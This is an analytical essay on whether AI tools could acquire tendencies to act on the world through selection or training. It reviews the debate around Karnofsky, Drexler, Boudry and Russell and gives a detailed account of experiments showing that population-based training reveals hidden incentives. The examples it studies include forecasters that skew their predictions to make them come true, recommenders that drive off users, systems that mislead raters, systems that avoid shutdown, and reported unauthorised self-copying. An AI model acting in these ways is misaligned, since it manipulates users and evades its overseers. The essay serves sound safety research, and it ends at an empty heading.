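# Whether selection or training could give tool AI a tendency to act on the world

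## Tools, services, agents and the question at issue

Tool AI is artificial intelligence that gives people information to use and takes no actions itself, such as map software that suggests a route. Since the early 2010s, people who study the dangers of very capable AI have argued over whether such systems would stay as passive as they look. One argument that they would compares them with animals, which protect themselves and compete for food because natural selection favoured ancestors that did so. A question-answering program has no such ancestry, so on this view it has no drives, meaning standing aims, such as self-preservation, that it would pursue across situations without being asked. Sceptics reply that other processes can also produce such behaviour. Developers choose which models to keep, some training methods reward results, and language models learn from the writing of people,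 who have drives of their own. The dispute is over whether any of this could push a system that only answers questions toward acting on the world.

### A map, a translator and a self-driving car

The tool idea entered the debate through a charity review. GiveWell, which evaluates charities, had received repeated requests to assess the Singularity Institute, a group that worked on the risks of AI that surpasses human ability. Holden Karnofsky, then GiveWell's co-executive director, explained in *Thoughts on the Singularity Institute (SI)* (2012) why GiveWell would not recommend it. He complained, among other things, that the institute seemed to neglect the difference between a tool and an agent.

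Karnofsky's example of a tool is Google Maps, which scores possible routes on things like distance and likely traffic, then displays the best one. A driver who dislikes the route can change the settings or ignore the advice. Karnofsky reduced the contrast between tools and agents to two short programs. Both start by calculating which action A would maximise some quantity P, given a fixed body of data D. The tool then shows the user what A is, what it would probably lead to and which alternatives also scored well, whereas the agent carries out A. The tool's program contains no instruction to make P large in the world, so Karnofsky saw no reason to expect trickery when it displays its results. He thought that even an AI far more intelligent than people could run this way.

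An agent is an AI system that chooses and carries out actions to bring about a result. A self-driving car, for example, may plan its route exactly as map software does, but it also drives the route.

Drexler (2019), in *Reframing Superintelligence*, came at the matter from software engineering and wrote about AI services. An AI service performs a bounded task on request and then stops. Language translation is the standard case: text goes in, text comes out, and the episode is over. Drexler was happy to grant the translator enormous knowledge, since psychology, history and chemistry all help with translating texts about them. Knowledge on that scale need not lead to strategic behaviour, on this view, because a developer who optimises the system for quality and efficiency concentrates its computation on the translation and nothing else. (Drexler's further claim, that engineering lacks the selection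 pressures behind animal drives, is a separate argument.)

Tools and services overlap but are not the same. A translation program that shows its output to a reader is both. The vision software inside a self-driving car performs a bounded service, but its output goes straight to the steering software without a person considering it first. Some services use agents, and Drexler counts task-focused agents among the products that AI developers would supply.

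### Outputs that owe something to their effects

A tool that only answers questions could still have a world-directed tendency, meaning a disposition to produce outputs because of their effects on the world, beyond giving the information the user asked for. Suppose a system forecasts whether companies will fail, and its only output is a probability. Its evidence puts one company's risk at 10%, but it reports 90%. The forecast alarms lenders, the company collapses as a result, and the forecast scores well. If training produced a habit of pessimistic forecasts because they come true in this way, the system has a world-directed tendency.

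Bengio, Richardson and colleagues (2026), in *Safety from Honesty in a Disinterested AI Predictor*, draw the same distinction, between a system that honestly predicts what people will do and what actions will cause, and one that makes predictions in order to influence outcomes. They call a predictor "disinterested" if it has no stake in which outcomes its predictions bring about. A disinterested predictor can still forecast the effects of its own published answers. *AI Safety* (2026) explains that this is harmless because causing a change does not improve the predictor's training score. Bengio and colleagues want to build such a system, though part of their design so far exists only as a list of requirements.

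The word "because" in the definition is awkward, and *Discovering Agents* (Kenton, Kumar and colleagues, 2022) offers a way to make it precise. Roughly, the paper defines agents as systems that would adapt their behaviour if their actions influenced the world in a different way. A rock that happens to be the right size to block a pipe reduces the flow of water effectively, but it would not change if the pipe were wider, so it is not an agent. If a heater were rewired to cool the room, its existing thermostat would carry on as before, but designers who knew about the rewiring in advance would have built a different thermostat. So the thermostat is not an agent on its own, but the thermostat together with the process that created it is. Kenton and colleagues reach the same conclusion about most systems that learn by trial and error, because the finished system no longer changes, but its training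 process would have produced a different system in a different environment.

A finished tool AI that answers questions may not calculate the consequences of its answers at all, but the consequences of answers it gave during training may still have shaped how it responds. In the bankruptcy example, if the link between forecasts and lenders were cut and the system retrained, its habit of making gloomy forecasts should vanish, because the habit would no longer help it in training.

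A tendency to act on the world is easy to confuse with the ability to plan. Map software plans without having such a tendency, and so does a chess program that shows a suggested move. *Reply to Holden on 'Tool AI'*, the answer to Karnofsky by Eliezer Yudkowsky of the Singularity Institute, argues that a powerful planning tool would work much like an agent internally. No program can check every possible action in a hard problem, so the tool would need a model of the world, shortcuts for searching it, and some way to explain the result. That seems right, but a plan made on request is still only the information the user wanted. Yudkowsky's better point is about how the tool explains its results. Suppose the software chooses its report by predicting how the user will respond. A patient asks for the cheapest way to be rid of a disease, and the software reports that death is near and unavoidable.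 The patient gives up and dies, which ends the disease at no cost. The report's effects have then influenced the software's choice of report, which Karnofsky's display step was supposed to prevent.

Connecting a model to other software does not give the model a tendency to act on the world. *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (2025) describes how easily someone could turn a pure predictor into an agent. The user writes a program, called scaffolding, that prompts the predictor for what an agent with a certain goal would do next, carries out the answer, feeds back the result and repeats. The combined system acts on the world, but its goal came from the user. This leaves open whether the model itself slants its answers toward effects that nobody requested.

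Leading models are now commonly run inside agents. OpenRouter's *State of AI 2026* reports that on its marketplace for many companies' models, agents' share of tokens (the word fragments that models read and write) rose from 19% in December 2025 to 79% in November 2026. These figures cover only one platform, and agents' share of tasks is presumably lower, because agents reread their own work dozens of times within a task. Still, the question about tool AI also applies to the models inside agents, and leaving them out would miss much of how people use AI.

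Information changes what people do. *Why Tool AIs Want to Be Agent AIs*, an essay mostly about why buyers will prefer agents, points out that people who ask for driving directions intend to drive. When many drivers follow the same software, traffic patterns shift, and everyone's journey can become slower even though each driver took the route that looked best. Map software therefore has large effects on the world, but it would have a world-directed tendency only if selection or training favoured its routes because of the traffic they cause. This could happen, for example, because jams on a few main roads are easier to predict than cars scattered across small ones.

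Some researchers doubt that anyone can draw a sharp line between tools and agents. In *Agency Is Frame-Dependent*, Abel, Barreto and colleagues (2025) start from a standard account on which an agent has a boundary, is the source of its own actions, has a goal, and adapts its behaviour to that goal. They argue that each condition depends on a choice the observer makes. For example, an observer can describe a broken thermostat that always sets the temperature to 20 degrees as having the goal of doing so, and a rock as having the goal of rolling downhill. To dismiss these goals, the observer needs a further principle about which goals count, and Abel and colleagues think the choice of principle is arbitrary. *A Quantifiable Information-Processing Hierarchy Provides a Necessary Condition for Detecting Agency* (2026) objects that this makes agency a fact about the observer's perspective instead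 of a fact about the system.

A middle position treats agency as a matter of degree. *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* breaks it into intelligence, affordances (the range of actions open to a system) and goal-directedness (preferring one outcome in the environment to another, all else being equal). A chess program is goal-directed because it prefers winning to losing. A program trained only to fit its data has no such preference, but it would have one if it artificially gave one category double weight.

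Abel and colleagues offer a philosophical argument, not a formal proof, but even if they are right, the question about tool AI mostly remains. One can fix the boundary around the trained model, hold the correct answer constant, vary the consequences of giving it, and see whether training yields different outputs. This test doesn't require first settling whether the model counts as an agent.

### How training shapes a system

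Most current AI systems are neural networks, which are very large formulas containing adjustable numbers called weights. To train one, developers need a loss, which is a number that measures how badly the network did on an example. For a language model that predicts the next word of a text, the usual loss is the negative logarithm of the probability it gave to the word that came next. The loss is about 0.69 if that probability was 0.5 and about 0.11 if it was 0.9.

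Gradient descent is the method that lowers the loss. For each weight w, the computer works out the slope of the loss L, meaning how much L would rise if w rose slightly, and then moves the weight a small step the other way:

new w = old w − η × (slope of L with respect to w)

The learning rate η sets the size of the step. Repeating this process over an enormous number of examples makes the network good at the task. When the examples are texts that people have already written, the network's predictions cannot change them, so influence over the world does not lower this loss.

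Reinforcement learning is used for tasks that have no correct answer to copy. The system tries something and receives a score called a reward, and the training algorithm makes high-scoring behaviour more likely. Because an action may lead to reward only at a later step, the algorithm is usually designed to maximise a discounted total, r₀ + γr₁ + γ²r₂ and so on, where r₀ is the present reward and γ is a number between 0 and 1. If γ is 0, only the present reward counts. Researchers call a system myopic when it is trained or disposed to improve only the present step's result.

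Developers usually train several models, perhaps a dozen with different learning rates, and continue with the best. The training of each model is an inner loop, and the slower process that compares, copies or adjusts whole models is an outer loop. In population-based training, the outer loop repeatedly replaces the worst models in a group with altered copies of the best. The inner loop may count each step's loss separately, while the outer loop scores the model after thousands of steps. The outer loop can therefore favor a model that has benefited from something it did much earlier.

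Whether any of this resembles evolution depends on what natural selection requires. In 1970 the biologist Richard Lewontin listed three conditions: members of a population must differ in their traits (variation), those differences must affect how many offspring they leave (differential fitness), and offspring must tend to resemble their parents in those traits (heredity). None of these conditions requires genes or life. A single network trained by gradient descent does not meet them, because there is no population and nothing leaves copies. Population-based training meets all three, so an outer training loop can be a form of natural selection even though the usual inner loop is not.

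### Present, revealed and pursued

A system may never learn a behaviour that would raise its score. Krueger, Maharaj and Leike (2020) provide terms for describing this in *Hidden Incentives for Auto-induced Distributional Shift*, and give the example of a news recommender that developers judge by how accurately it predicts clicks.

Suppose a recommender has 100 users. It predicts 50 of them correctly 90% of the time and the other 50 only 60% of the time, for an overall accuracy of 75%. If 40 of the harder-to-predict users get annoyed and leave, accuracy rises to 85%, although the recommender is no better at predicting any individual user.

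An incentive is present when a behaviour would improve the score, so the incentive to drive away difficult users is present here. An incentive is revealed when a learner with enough capacity and experience would learn the behaviour more often than chance. A myopic recommender that learns only from whether this user clicked on this article cannot connect its choices with which users visit next month, so the incentive stays hidden from it. Adding an outer loop that compares whole recommenders by their accuracy at the end of the month may reveal the incentive, because recommenders that drive away difficult users will tend to score higher. Krueger and colleagues built small experiments to test whether this happens.

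A trained system pursues the incentive when it actually does what the incentive rewards. It may not pursue a revealed incentive, perhaps because it is too hard to learn which articles drive people off, or because changing the tastes of the users who remain works better. This makes good behaviour difficult to interpret. If a recommender keeps its difficult users, its training may hide the incentive, or it may simply be too small or too briefly trained to drive them off, or have kept them by chance. Bad behaviour can also be misread, since a recommender from which the incentive is completely hidden can still annoy people into leaving by accident.

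## The argument that drives come only from evolution

The case for expecting AI systems to stay passive because they did not evolve has three premises and a conclusion:

1. Every known drive arose in organisms that had to keep themselves going, as wholes, in order to leave copies.
2. Machine learning adjusts a model's parameters, such as its weights, so that it performs better on tasks.
3. The training objective does not include the system's own persistence.
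4. Organism-like drives therefore do not appear in AI systems by default.

The words "by default" do not rule out someone programming a survival drive on purpose. Both sides accept that this is possible, but they disagree about whether ordinary training could produce such a drive by accident.

### Clever animals and dominant ones

A popular version of the argument appeared in *Don't Fear the Terminator* (2019), a Scientific American article by the neuroscientist Tony Zador and Yann LeCun, an AI researcher at Facebook. They think people fear an AI takeover because intelligence helped our primate ancestors dominate one another and so leave more offspring, which makes intelligence and dominance seem inseparable. They describe intelligence as an adaptation, like horns or claws, that helps a creature pursue its goals. In their view, natural selection supplied those goals and gave even the simplest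 animals a survival instinct. AI systems did not evolve this way, they argue, and so never needed such an instinct. "In AI, intelligence and survival are decoupled," they write, and the intelligence can serve whatever goals people set.

Zador and LeCun conclude from the behavior of other intelligent species that seeking dominance has more to do with testosterone than with intelligence. Female Asian elephants live in close cooperative groups with no clear hierarchy, while males, whose social ties are looser, often fight for dominance because only the strongest get to mate. Orangutans live mostly alone, and the only fights are occasional ones between males over females.

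This is decent evidence that an animal can be intelligent without being domineering, but it has little bearing on the drive to survive. A female elephant who never competes for rank still runs from a fire. None of the species in the article is both intelligent and indifferent to its own death, so Zador and LeCun have to base their claim about survival entirely on the different history of AI systems.

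The psychologist Steven Pinker came closer to the question of survival in a podcast debate, the Future of Life Institute's *Steven Pinker and Stuart Russell on the Foundations* (2020). He said that his phone does nothing to stop him dropping it into a toilet, and that a manufacturer could program a phone to whine as its battery ran down, but nobody would buy it. Even some living things give up their lives for other goals. A honeybee that stings to defend its colony dies because its barbed stinger tears loose.

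The bee complicates the first premise, because natural selection favours staying alive only as a means of getting genes copied. A worker bee's genes are copied mainly through the queen, so dying for the colony can help to spread them. In *Why HAL 9000 Was Afraid to Die and Real AIs Aren't*, an essay for the website Human Progress, the philosopher Maarten Boudry treats the bee as an exception but gives the same general account. He traces all goal-directed behaviour in organisms to gene copying, and says that creatures pursue safety, food and status because those things usually helped their ancestors to reproduce.

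### What organisms need and AI can do without

Drexler (2026), in *The Resource Frame*, calls the habit of expecting AI to behave like an animal the "creature frame", and proposes thinking of AI as a pool of abilities that people can shape and combine. Evolution depended on an unbroken chain of DNA copying going back billions of years, and any organism that failed to maintain itself dropped out of the chain. Developers, by contrast, keep parameters that reduce the loss, network designs that learn efficiently, training procedures that reliably give useful systems, and data that leads to the behaviour they want. They do not aim for a system that keeps itself going at any of these levels.

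Drexler lists five features that organisms cannot do without and AI systems can:

| Feature | In organisms | In AI systems |
|---|---|---|
| Reproduction | Species persist only through it | People or other software can build and copy the system |
| Self-modification | Growth, healing and learning require it | Developers can update the system from outside |
| Continuity | Death ends an organism's contribution to evolution | Users can start the system when they need it |
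| Acting on the world | An organism must act to survive | The system can persist without acting, and can respond without initiating anything |
| Goal-directedness | All abilities serve reproductive fitness | The system learns a range of patterns and needs no goals of its own |

Training also makes more use of failure than evolution does. An organism that dies before reproducing adds nothing to later generations, but gradient descent uses the errors of a half-trained network to adjust its weights. A laboratory can also adopt another's invention as soon as it reads about it, whereas bats could never copy the wings of birds.

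Drexler argues that a system can accumulate knowledge without having a lasting self. In fleet learning, many copies of a deployed system pool their experience and share the resulting updates, so every copy improves and the knowledge persists even if no particular copy does. This is his answer to the objection that useful assistants will need long memories, and that a system with a long memory starts to look like an individual with a future to protect.

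Drexler adds that a self with a drive to preserve itself isn't useful for performing tasks. This claim is less certain, because a delivery robot that stays away from stairs completes more deliveries than one that falls down them.

In *Instrumental succession*, Estep (2026) accepts most of this contrast but is still worried. AI systems have no reproductive drive and need not compete for mates, and leading language models have no final goal of their own, because each user brings a different one. But the companies that run these models protect them from attack, guard against unauthorised copies, and gather money and computing power to improve them. People are already doing for AI much of what a self-preserving AI would do for itself, and Estep expects control to pass gradually to AI systems as a result, without the systems needing any drive of their own.

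### Having nothing at stake

Boudry bases the argument on what a system stands to gain. *The Selfish Machine* (Boudry, 2025) proposed that anyone wondering whether to fear a superhuman computer should ask whether it evolved through natural selection. *What Does AI Want?* (2026) explains why, using a moth with deceptive markings on its wings. The moth does not know that its markings deceive, and its genes have no thoughts. Boudry still says the genes have an interest in the deception, because how common they become depends on whether it works. A "locus of interest" requires this kind of feedback, in which success leads to more copies. A deployed language model that misleads a user has no such locus, because whether it is copied in the future does not depend on whether the user believes it.

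Boudry separates two meanings of "goal". An evolved creature has drives that hold across situations and belong to a self that protects itself, whereas a program has narrow targets that apply only in a particular context. A chess program plays to win, but it doesn't resist being switched off one move before checkmate.

The weak point is that Boudry considers only the deployed model. Drives come from past selection and can outlast the stakes that produced them. A mule is almost always sterile, so caution does not improve its chances of having offspring, but it still shies away from a cliff edge because it inherited caution from horses and donkeys, whose chances it did improve. For an AI system, the corresponding history is training, when whether a behaviour persists does depend on its results. If misleading human raters earned a model reward thousands of times, the habit could survive into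 deployment, even though the model would then have nothing at stake in Boudry's sense.

Boudry also allows that behaviour after deployment affects later models. *Are the Brooms Multiplying Yet?* (2026) observes that AI companies respond to deceptive behaviour by retraining their models and selecting against it in later releases. Boudry calls this domestication, because people do the selecting.

### Sufficient but not necessary

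Even if all three premises are true, the conclusion doesn't follow without another premise, that only natural selection can produce drives. Natural selection has produced drives in a great many organisms, which is good evidence that it is sufficient, at least with enough generations and real competition. In Quillette's *Why AI Is Not About to Go Feral* (2026), Boudry accordingly calls it a proven mechanism for producing selfish creatures. But the argument infers that AI has no drives because natural selection didn't shape it, and that inference is valid only if natural selection is necessary for drives. Similarly, rain is sufficient to wet a street, but the lack of rain doesn't prove that the street is dry, because someone may have used a hose.

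To find out whether selection is necessary, one would have to look at intelligent systems that did not evolve, and until recently there weren't any. Boudry uses this fact against people who expect AI to resemble animals: they have only ever met evolved agents, so they assume that digital ones will have the same drives. That is a fair warning, but the same shortage of cases makes it hard to know that other processes *cannot* produce drives. Before people built aircraft, every creature that could fly owed its wings to natural selection, and a naturalist who concluded that nothing else could produce flight would have been wrong. (Engineers meant their aircraft to fly, of course, so the comparison doesn't show that anyone could create a survival drive by accident.)

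Boudry makes the stronger claim that a desire for self-preservation or dominance must either be programmed directly or arise over thousands of generations of blind selection. But most of what language models can do came about in neither way. For example, they learned to translate Polish into Korean by training on text, without programmers writing the rules or generations of blind selection. For Boudry's claim to hold, there would have to be some special reason why training can produce the ability to translate but not a drive.

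The best support for the argument that drives come only from evolution is the premise that persistence is not in the training objective. That premise is not enough, because a process can favour a trait that is not in its objective. Natural selection in effect scores genes by how many copies they leave. Hunger and a fear of heights are not part of that score, but they spread because they raised it. Training can likewise favour any tendency that raises the score under training conditions. For the argument to work, persisting or influencing the world must also not help a system meet the training objective.

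The stronger premise holds for a model learning to predict existing text, because its predictions don't change the text and ordinarily don't affect whether the training run continues. It may not hold for a system rewarded according to how people react or how a long task turns out, depending on the details. In a related reply to Zador and LeCun, the computer scientist Stuart Russell argued that a robot sent to fetch coffee has a reason to avoid being switched off even if nobody gave it a survival instinct.

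Chess programs are Boudry's main evidence on the other side. Developers have selected them for playing strength for decades, and although they now far outplay the best humans, they are no harder to control. This counts against the idea that ability alone brings a will to dominate. But the programs could only make moves on the board, and no move could stop someone from switching them off. In Krueger and colleagues' terms, the incentive to resist was never present, so it is not surprising that the finished programs don't resist.

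The geneticist Walter Bodmer goes further than Boudry. In *Some Thoughts on AI Stimulated by Michael Wooldridge's Book* (2022), he holds that computers can never threaten human existence unless they learn to replicate without human help, except by accidentally setting off a nuclear explosion that kills everyone. But if a computer that can't replicate could end humanity by accident, then replication is not necessary for the threat. Bodmer is right that Darwinian evolution requires replication, but a computer that can't replicate could still become dangerous in some way other than by evolving.

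There is also some evidence that AI systems can behave in ways people associate with evolved creatures without having evolved. In *Reply to Boudry*, Müller, Steels and Szathmáry (2026), two biologists and an AI researcher, cite experiments in which AI systems copied themselves without explicit prompting, and others in which systems exploited weaknesses in computers to make unauthorised copies. They say that evolution did not cause this behaviour. The experiments don't establish a standing drive, since a system may copy itself as a step in some task or because it is imitating a story about AI.

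### No survival drive, but still acting on the world

Even if AI systems have no built-in drive for survival, they could still try to change the world. The bankruptcy forecaster with a habit of gloomy forecasts, for example, could be completely indifferent to being deleted.

In *The Resource Frame*, Drexler maintains that foundational survival drives do not emerge by default from current machine learning, but says that AI systems "can and do" behave in goal-directed ways. He also accepts the usual arguments that self-protection is a useful step toward other goals, provided that the system acts on a final goal and doesn't merely reason about one.

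Drexler describes this difference as one between foundational and contingent agency. Agency is foundational when survival and reproduction organise everything a creature does, as they do in animals. It is contingent when it results from particular conditions or design choices. Drexler's examples include reinforcement learning in which a system interacts with an environment, training on records of human behaviour, designs that maintain a goal over time, and the pursuit of profit by companies or AI systems.

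Drexler points out that training a system to win a game does not train it to want to play often, or at all. This applies even to reinforcement learning, which might look like the closest thing to evolution on that list. Rewards change the system's parameters and do not add up to a store of value that it tries to increase. The argument holds when each game is scored separately and the system cannot affect how many games it plays. It does not settle what the system learns to do *within* a game, where staying in play until the end may be the only way to win.

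Calling the agency "contingent" means only that it depends on conditions, and those conditions may be very common. All large language models learn from human writing, so they already meet one of Drexler's conditions.

Drexler also expects contingent agency to be easier to deal with, because developers can change the training or restrict the design, and governments can make rules. That is plausible, but a tendency's origin does not determine how hard it is to remove. Breeders weakened drives that wolves had evolved. A habit that a model picked up in training might be hard to remove if doing so would also damage abilities that the developer wants to keep.

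### Safe designs and the designs people build

Drexler also argues that people who see AI as a kind of creature have to show that dangerous autonomous agency emerges in *all* sufficiently capable AI, while Drexler has to show only that there is *some* way to build highly capable systems that remain bounded and steerable. Drexler's example is a system organised like a large organisation. Some models draft alternative plans, others evaluate them, and people choose between them. Further models then carry out tasks with limited authority and resources, while others monitor the results. Drexler says this would reduce risk without eliminating it.

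This works as a reply to the universal claim, since one safe design is enough to refute it. But Russell doesn't make that claim. In the Future of Life Institute debate, he said he did not find it particularly plausible that superintelligent AI would destroy humanity, partly because there would probably be early warnings. He compared himself to a nuclear engineer who notices that everyone is building reactors with the same failure mode. To answer the engineer, one would have to show that all the reactors people actually build are safe, which is also a universal claim. Showing that a safer reactor is possible would not be enough.

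Suppose companies build 200 powerful systems, and each has an independent 1% chance of acquiring a harmful tendency. The chance that at least one acquires it is 1 − 0.99²⁰⁰, or about 87%, even though safe designs exist and nearly every system is safe. Real systems are not independent, because companies copy one another's methods, and a single faulty system might do little harm. Still, we can infer very little from the existence of safe designs about whether anyone will build an unsafe one. *Investigating the role of agency in AI x-risk* takes a similar view of Drexler's earlier work on AI services, arguing that advanced AI need not consist of agents but that there may be pressures in that direction.

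In a 2019 Facebook thread, preserved as *Debate on Instrumental Convergence between LeCun, Russell, Bengio, Zador, and More*, LeCun and Russell argued about what people would build. LeCun thought that one would have to be "unbelievably stupid" to give a superintelligent machine open-ended objectives without safeguards, and compared it to building cars without brakes. Richard Mallah, another participant, replied that there are too many caveats to write into an objective, and that people have strong incentives to make money from AI before it is safe enough. LeCun then said that Facebook had stopped maximising clicks several years earlier. Russell took this as proof that a company had put the wrong objective into a system that reached billions of people, while LeCun saw it as an ordinary case of noticing a bad side effect and correcting it.

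Both readings of the event are reasonable. Facebook had time to change course, but it is unclear whether developers of more powerful systems will have time too. Yoshua Bengio, who moderated the exchange, worried that they might not, because more capable agents are better at exploiting a badly chosen objective and their mistakes do more harm.

LeCun also said in the thread that essentially no AI system was autonomous, because developers trained their systems in advance and the systems then carried out their tasks without regard to the objective. Developers still do most training in advance. But agents that choose their own steps now account for most of the tokens on OpenRouter's marketplace, so the bounded systems that Drexler describes are only some of the systems people have built.

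## Population selection on top of ordinary training

Population-based training is the part of machine learning most like natural selection. Krueger and colleagues used it to test whether selection could make a passive system influence its surroundings. They took simple learners that ordinary training kept myopic, put an outer loop of selection on top, and left the learners' losses and rewards alone. Many of the learners then gave up reward, or gave wrong answers, in ways that made their later tasks easier. (Three of the researchers had raised the idea with Shane Legg in an earlier workshop paper, *Misleading meta-objectives and hidden incentives for distributional shift*.)

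### How earlier outputs enter later scores

A model's loss depends on its parameters, written θ, and on the state of the world it is working in, written s. For a news recommender, s includes who uses the site and what they like. The loss at step t is then L(θ, sₜ). If the model's outputs affect the world, the next state depends on them:

sₜ₊₁ = f(sₜ, output at step t)

Krueger and colleagues call this kind of change auto-induced distributional shift, in which the model's own behaviour alters the mix of cases it receives. If a crash predictor trained in summer meets snowy roads in winter, the mix also changes, but the predictor did not cause it. Some self-caused shifts are welcome. For example, a working collision-warning system should encounter fewer collisions.

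Gradient descent, the usual inner loop, computes how L(θ, sₜ) would change if θ changed slightly and sₜ stayed the same. It does not account for how a different θ at earlier steps would have produced a different sₜ.

The outer loop's scores include that effect, although the loop doesn't calculate it either. After T steps, it compares L(θᵢ, sᵢ) for each model i, where sᵢ is the state model i has reached. The procedure doesn't distinguish a model that became better at the task from one that made the task easier, for example by driving off difficult users.

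In Krueger and colleagues' version, the outer loop replaces the worst 20% of learners with copies of the best 20% every T steps. It then randomly alters settings such as the learning rate. Most outer loops adjust only such settings, but population-based training also copies the learners' parameters many times in a single training run, which gives it more control over what the learners end up doing.

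### A dilemma against one's own past

One of the experiments is a prisoner's dilemma in which each learner plays against its own previous move. At every step it either defects or cooperates, and the reward depends on this choice and the one before:

| | Defects now | Cooperates now |
|---|---|---|
| Defected last time | −1/2 | −1 |
| Cooperated last time | 1/2 | 0 |

Defecting gives the learner 1/2 more immediate reward than cooperating, whatever it did on the previous step, but lowers its next reward by 1. A learner that always defects therefore averages −1/2 per step, while one that always cooperates averages 0.

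Cooperation sounds like the good outcome, but here it counts as failure. The learner is supposed to be myopic (its γ is 0), and a myopic learner will defect. If it cooperates, it is accepting less now and getting a better situation later. (With a discounted total, the gain on the next step would be worth γ, so cooperating would pay whenever γ was above 1/2.)

Each learner had one adjustable number, which set its probability of defecting. The inner loop was REINFORCE, a standard reinforcement learning algorithm. Without an outer loop, the learners almost always learned to defect. With population-based training as the outer loop and a large population, they often cooperated, even though the outer loop was not designed to favor learners that valued future reward. It judged each learner only by its reward on the last step of the interval.

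For example, suppose 10 of 100 learners always cooperate and the rest always defect. When the outer loop compares them, the cooperators get 0 and the defectors get −1/2. The best 20 are the 10 cooperators and 10 of the defectors, and copying these over the worst 20 brings the number of cooperators to 20. From then on, the best 20 are all cooperators and the worst 20 are all defectors, so the number rises to 40, 60, 80 and 100. Five rounds of selection eliminate defection without any individual learner having learned that cooperation does better.

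The example assumes an interval of at least two steps. A copy inherits its parent's parameters but not its past, so a cooperator copied into a defector's place gets −1 on its first move and 0 after that. The example also leaves out inner training, which keeps pushing every cooperator back toward defecting. The result therefore depends on whether selection or inner training is faster.

Krueger and colleagues tried populations of 10, 100 and 1,000 and found that cooperation required a large population and short intervals between steps of the outer loop. A large population is more likely to include a few learners that happen to cooperate unusually often, and the outer loop multiplies them. Short intervals leave inner training less time to undo the effect of each outer-loop step.

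### A wrong forecast that pays

Another experiment is closer to tool AI, because the learner only makes predictions. At each step it predicts two random numbers, y₁ and y₂, both with mean zero. The variance of y₂ is always 1, while the variance of y₁ is σ² when the hidden state s is 1 and zero when s is 0. The loss is the squared error, so the best prediction for both numbers is zero. However, if the learner predicts more than 0.5 for y₂, s is 0 at the next step, which makes y₁ perfectly predictable.

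Predicting c instead of zero for y₂ adds c² to the expected squared error. A forecast just above 0.5 therefore raises the expected error by about 0.25 now and lowers it by σ² at the next step. If σ² is greater than 0.25, a learner that always gives this wrong forecast has a lower average loss than one that always gives the right forecast.

Gradient descent alone passed this test. When Krueger and colleagues added population-based training, large populations often failed it and settled on high forecasts for y₂.

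These forecasts fit the definition of a world-directed tendency because the wrong answer persists through its effect on the next problem. But the learner is only a pair of numbers, with no model of its environment, no ability to plan, and nothing resembling a wish to survive. So a tendency to influence the world can appear in a system far too simple to have a drive.

### Getting the same behaviour without evolution

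Population-based training is a form of natural selection, so someone who thinks drives come only from evolution could accept everything so far. Krueger and colleagues also ran two controls whose results are harder to reconcile with that view.

One control replaced population-based training with a second layer of REINFORCE. This outer loop adjusted the parameters to increase the total reward over the last T steps, rather than copying successful learners over unsuccessful ones. Cooperation appeared when T was greater than 1 but not when T was 1. A scoring period longer than one step was therefore enough to reveal the incentive, without anything like reproduction.

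A longer scoring period cannot be the whole explanation, though, because population-based training produced cooperation even with an interval of one step, when the outer loop scored learners on the same single reward as the inner loop. Krueger and colleagues suggest that the outer loop was picking up a correlation. A learner that cooperates now probably also cooperated on the previous step, so it is probably receiving the higher rewards that follow cooperation. Cooperators therefore tend to be in better situations than the learners the outer loop compares them with.

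The paper illustrates this with five learners that all cooperate until one switches to defecting. The defector gets 1/2 while the others get 0, so the outer loop copies it over one of the cooperators. On the next step the new defector gets 1/2, but the original gets −1/2 because it defected last time. The original is now the worst of the five, so the next copy replaces it instead of another cooperator. If one continues the arithmetic, both defectors then get −1/2 and the outer loop starts replacing them with cooperators, so each defector gains only once and defection doesn't spread.

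The other control had no outer loop. Krueger and colleagues used Q-learning, which estimates the reward for each action and usually takes the action with the higher estimate. They set γ to 0, so the estimates covered only the immediate reward, and had the learner choose at random 10% of the time. In three of five runs, it kept cooperating 80 to 90% of the time.

The same correlation explains this. The learner cannot observe its previous move, so it estimates the reward for each action by averaging over whatever came before. If it had cooperated and defected equally often on the previous step, defecting would average 0 and cooperating −1/2, and the learner would defect. But a learner that favours cooperating usually cooperates just after cooperating, for a reward of 0, while one that favours defecting usually defects just after defecting, for a reward of −1/2. Cooperation therefore looks better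 than it would if each action followed both previous moves equally often.

When a cooperating learner defects at random, it gets 1/2, which raises its estimate for defecting. Once that estimate exceeds its estimate for cooperating, the learner defects repeatedly, gets −1/2 each time, and soon switches back to cooperating. In the cooperating runs, both estimates stayed around −0.07. In the defecting runs, the estimate for defecting settled near −0.45, as expected if the learner defected 95% of the time (0.95 × −1/2 + 0.05 × 1/2 = −0.45).

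A theoretical result may explain why the estimates never separated. *Infra-Bayesian Reinforcement Learning Agents Outperform Classical RL For Worst-Case Robustness* (2026) summarises a 2021 result by Bell and colleagues about learners that estimate the value of actions when the rewards depend on the learner's own policy. Such learners can settle only on a "ratifiable" policy, which roughly means that no other action looks better to a learner already following it. Steady cooperation isn't ratifiable in this game because defecting after a cooperative move gives a reward of 1/2, so the learner can keep returning to cooperation but cannot settle on it.

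The Q-learning control is weaker evidence than it appears from three runs out of five. In a larger set of 30 runs that included those five, only 10 learners mostly cooperated. Even those 10 had to start having just cooperated, with one artificial memory of defecting and receiving −1/2. Without this start, learners always learned to defect. However, the cooperation continued when Krueger and colleagues extended the runs from 3,000 steps to 50,000.

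Still, a single Q-learner has no offspring or rivals, so if it can end up sacrificing present reward for a better future state, natural selection is not necessary for that kind of behaviour. The controls do not provide direct evidence about whether evolution is necessary for a *drive*, since none of these learners acquired one.

### A simulated news site

Krueger and colleagues designed the prisoner's dilemma and the forecasting problem as "unit tests", so simple that a learner would almost certainly pursue any incentive its training revealed. They also built a somewhat richer simulation of a news site, with 10 types of user and 10 types of article. The recommender is a small neural network that learns to predict which article a user will click. Each recommendation makes users more interested in the kind of article they saw and changes their loyalty to the site according to how much they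 liked the article.

The researchers trained 20 recommenders together and selected for accuracy every 10 steps. They ran 20 trials with selection and 20 without, from matching starting points. Selection helped the recommenders learn faster and predict more accurately. It also made users' interests drift sooner and further, and made the audience change faster. After a few hundred steps, the audience was typically a single type of user.

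Every recommendation changes the users in this simulation, and a more accurate recommender shows people more of what they already like, which strengthens their existing tastes. Extra drift alone therefore doesn't establish an incentive, so Krueger and colleagues compared recommenders with the same accuracy. Below about 60% accuracy, the ones trained with selection caused less drift than the others, and above it they caused more. The researchers interpret this to mean that only fairly strong recommenders can pick up the incentive.

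That is plausible, but accuracy is an imperfect control. Recommenders trained with selection reach a given accuracy sooner, so they have less time to change their users, which might explain the smaller drift at the low end. The simulation gives stronger evidence that selection can increase a recommender's influence on its users than it gives for any particular threshold.

### Moving learners between environments

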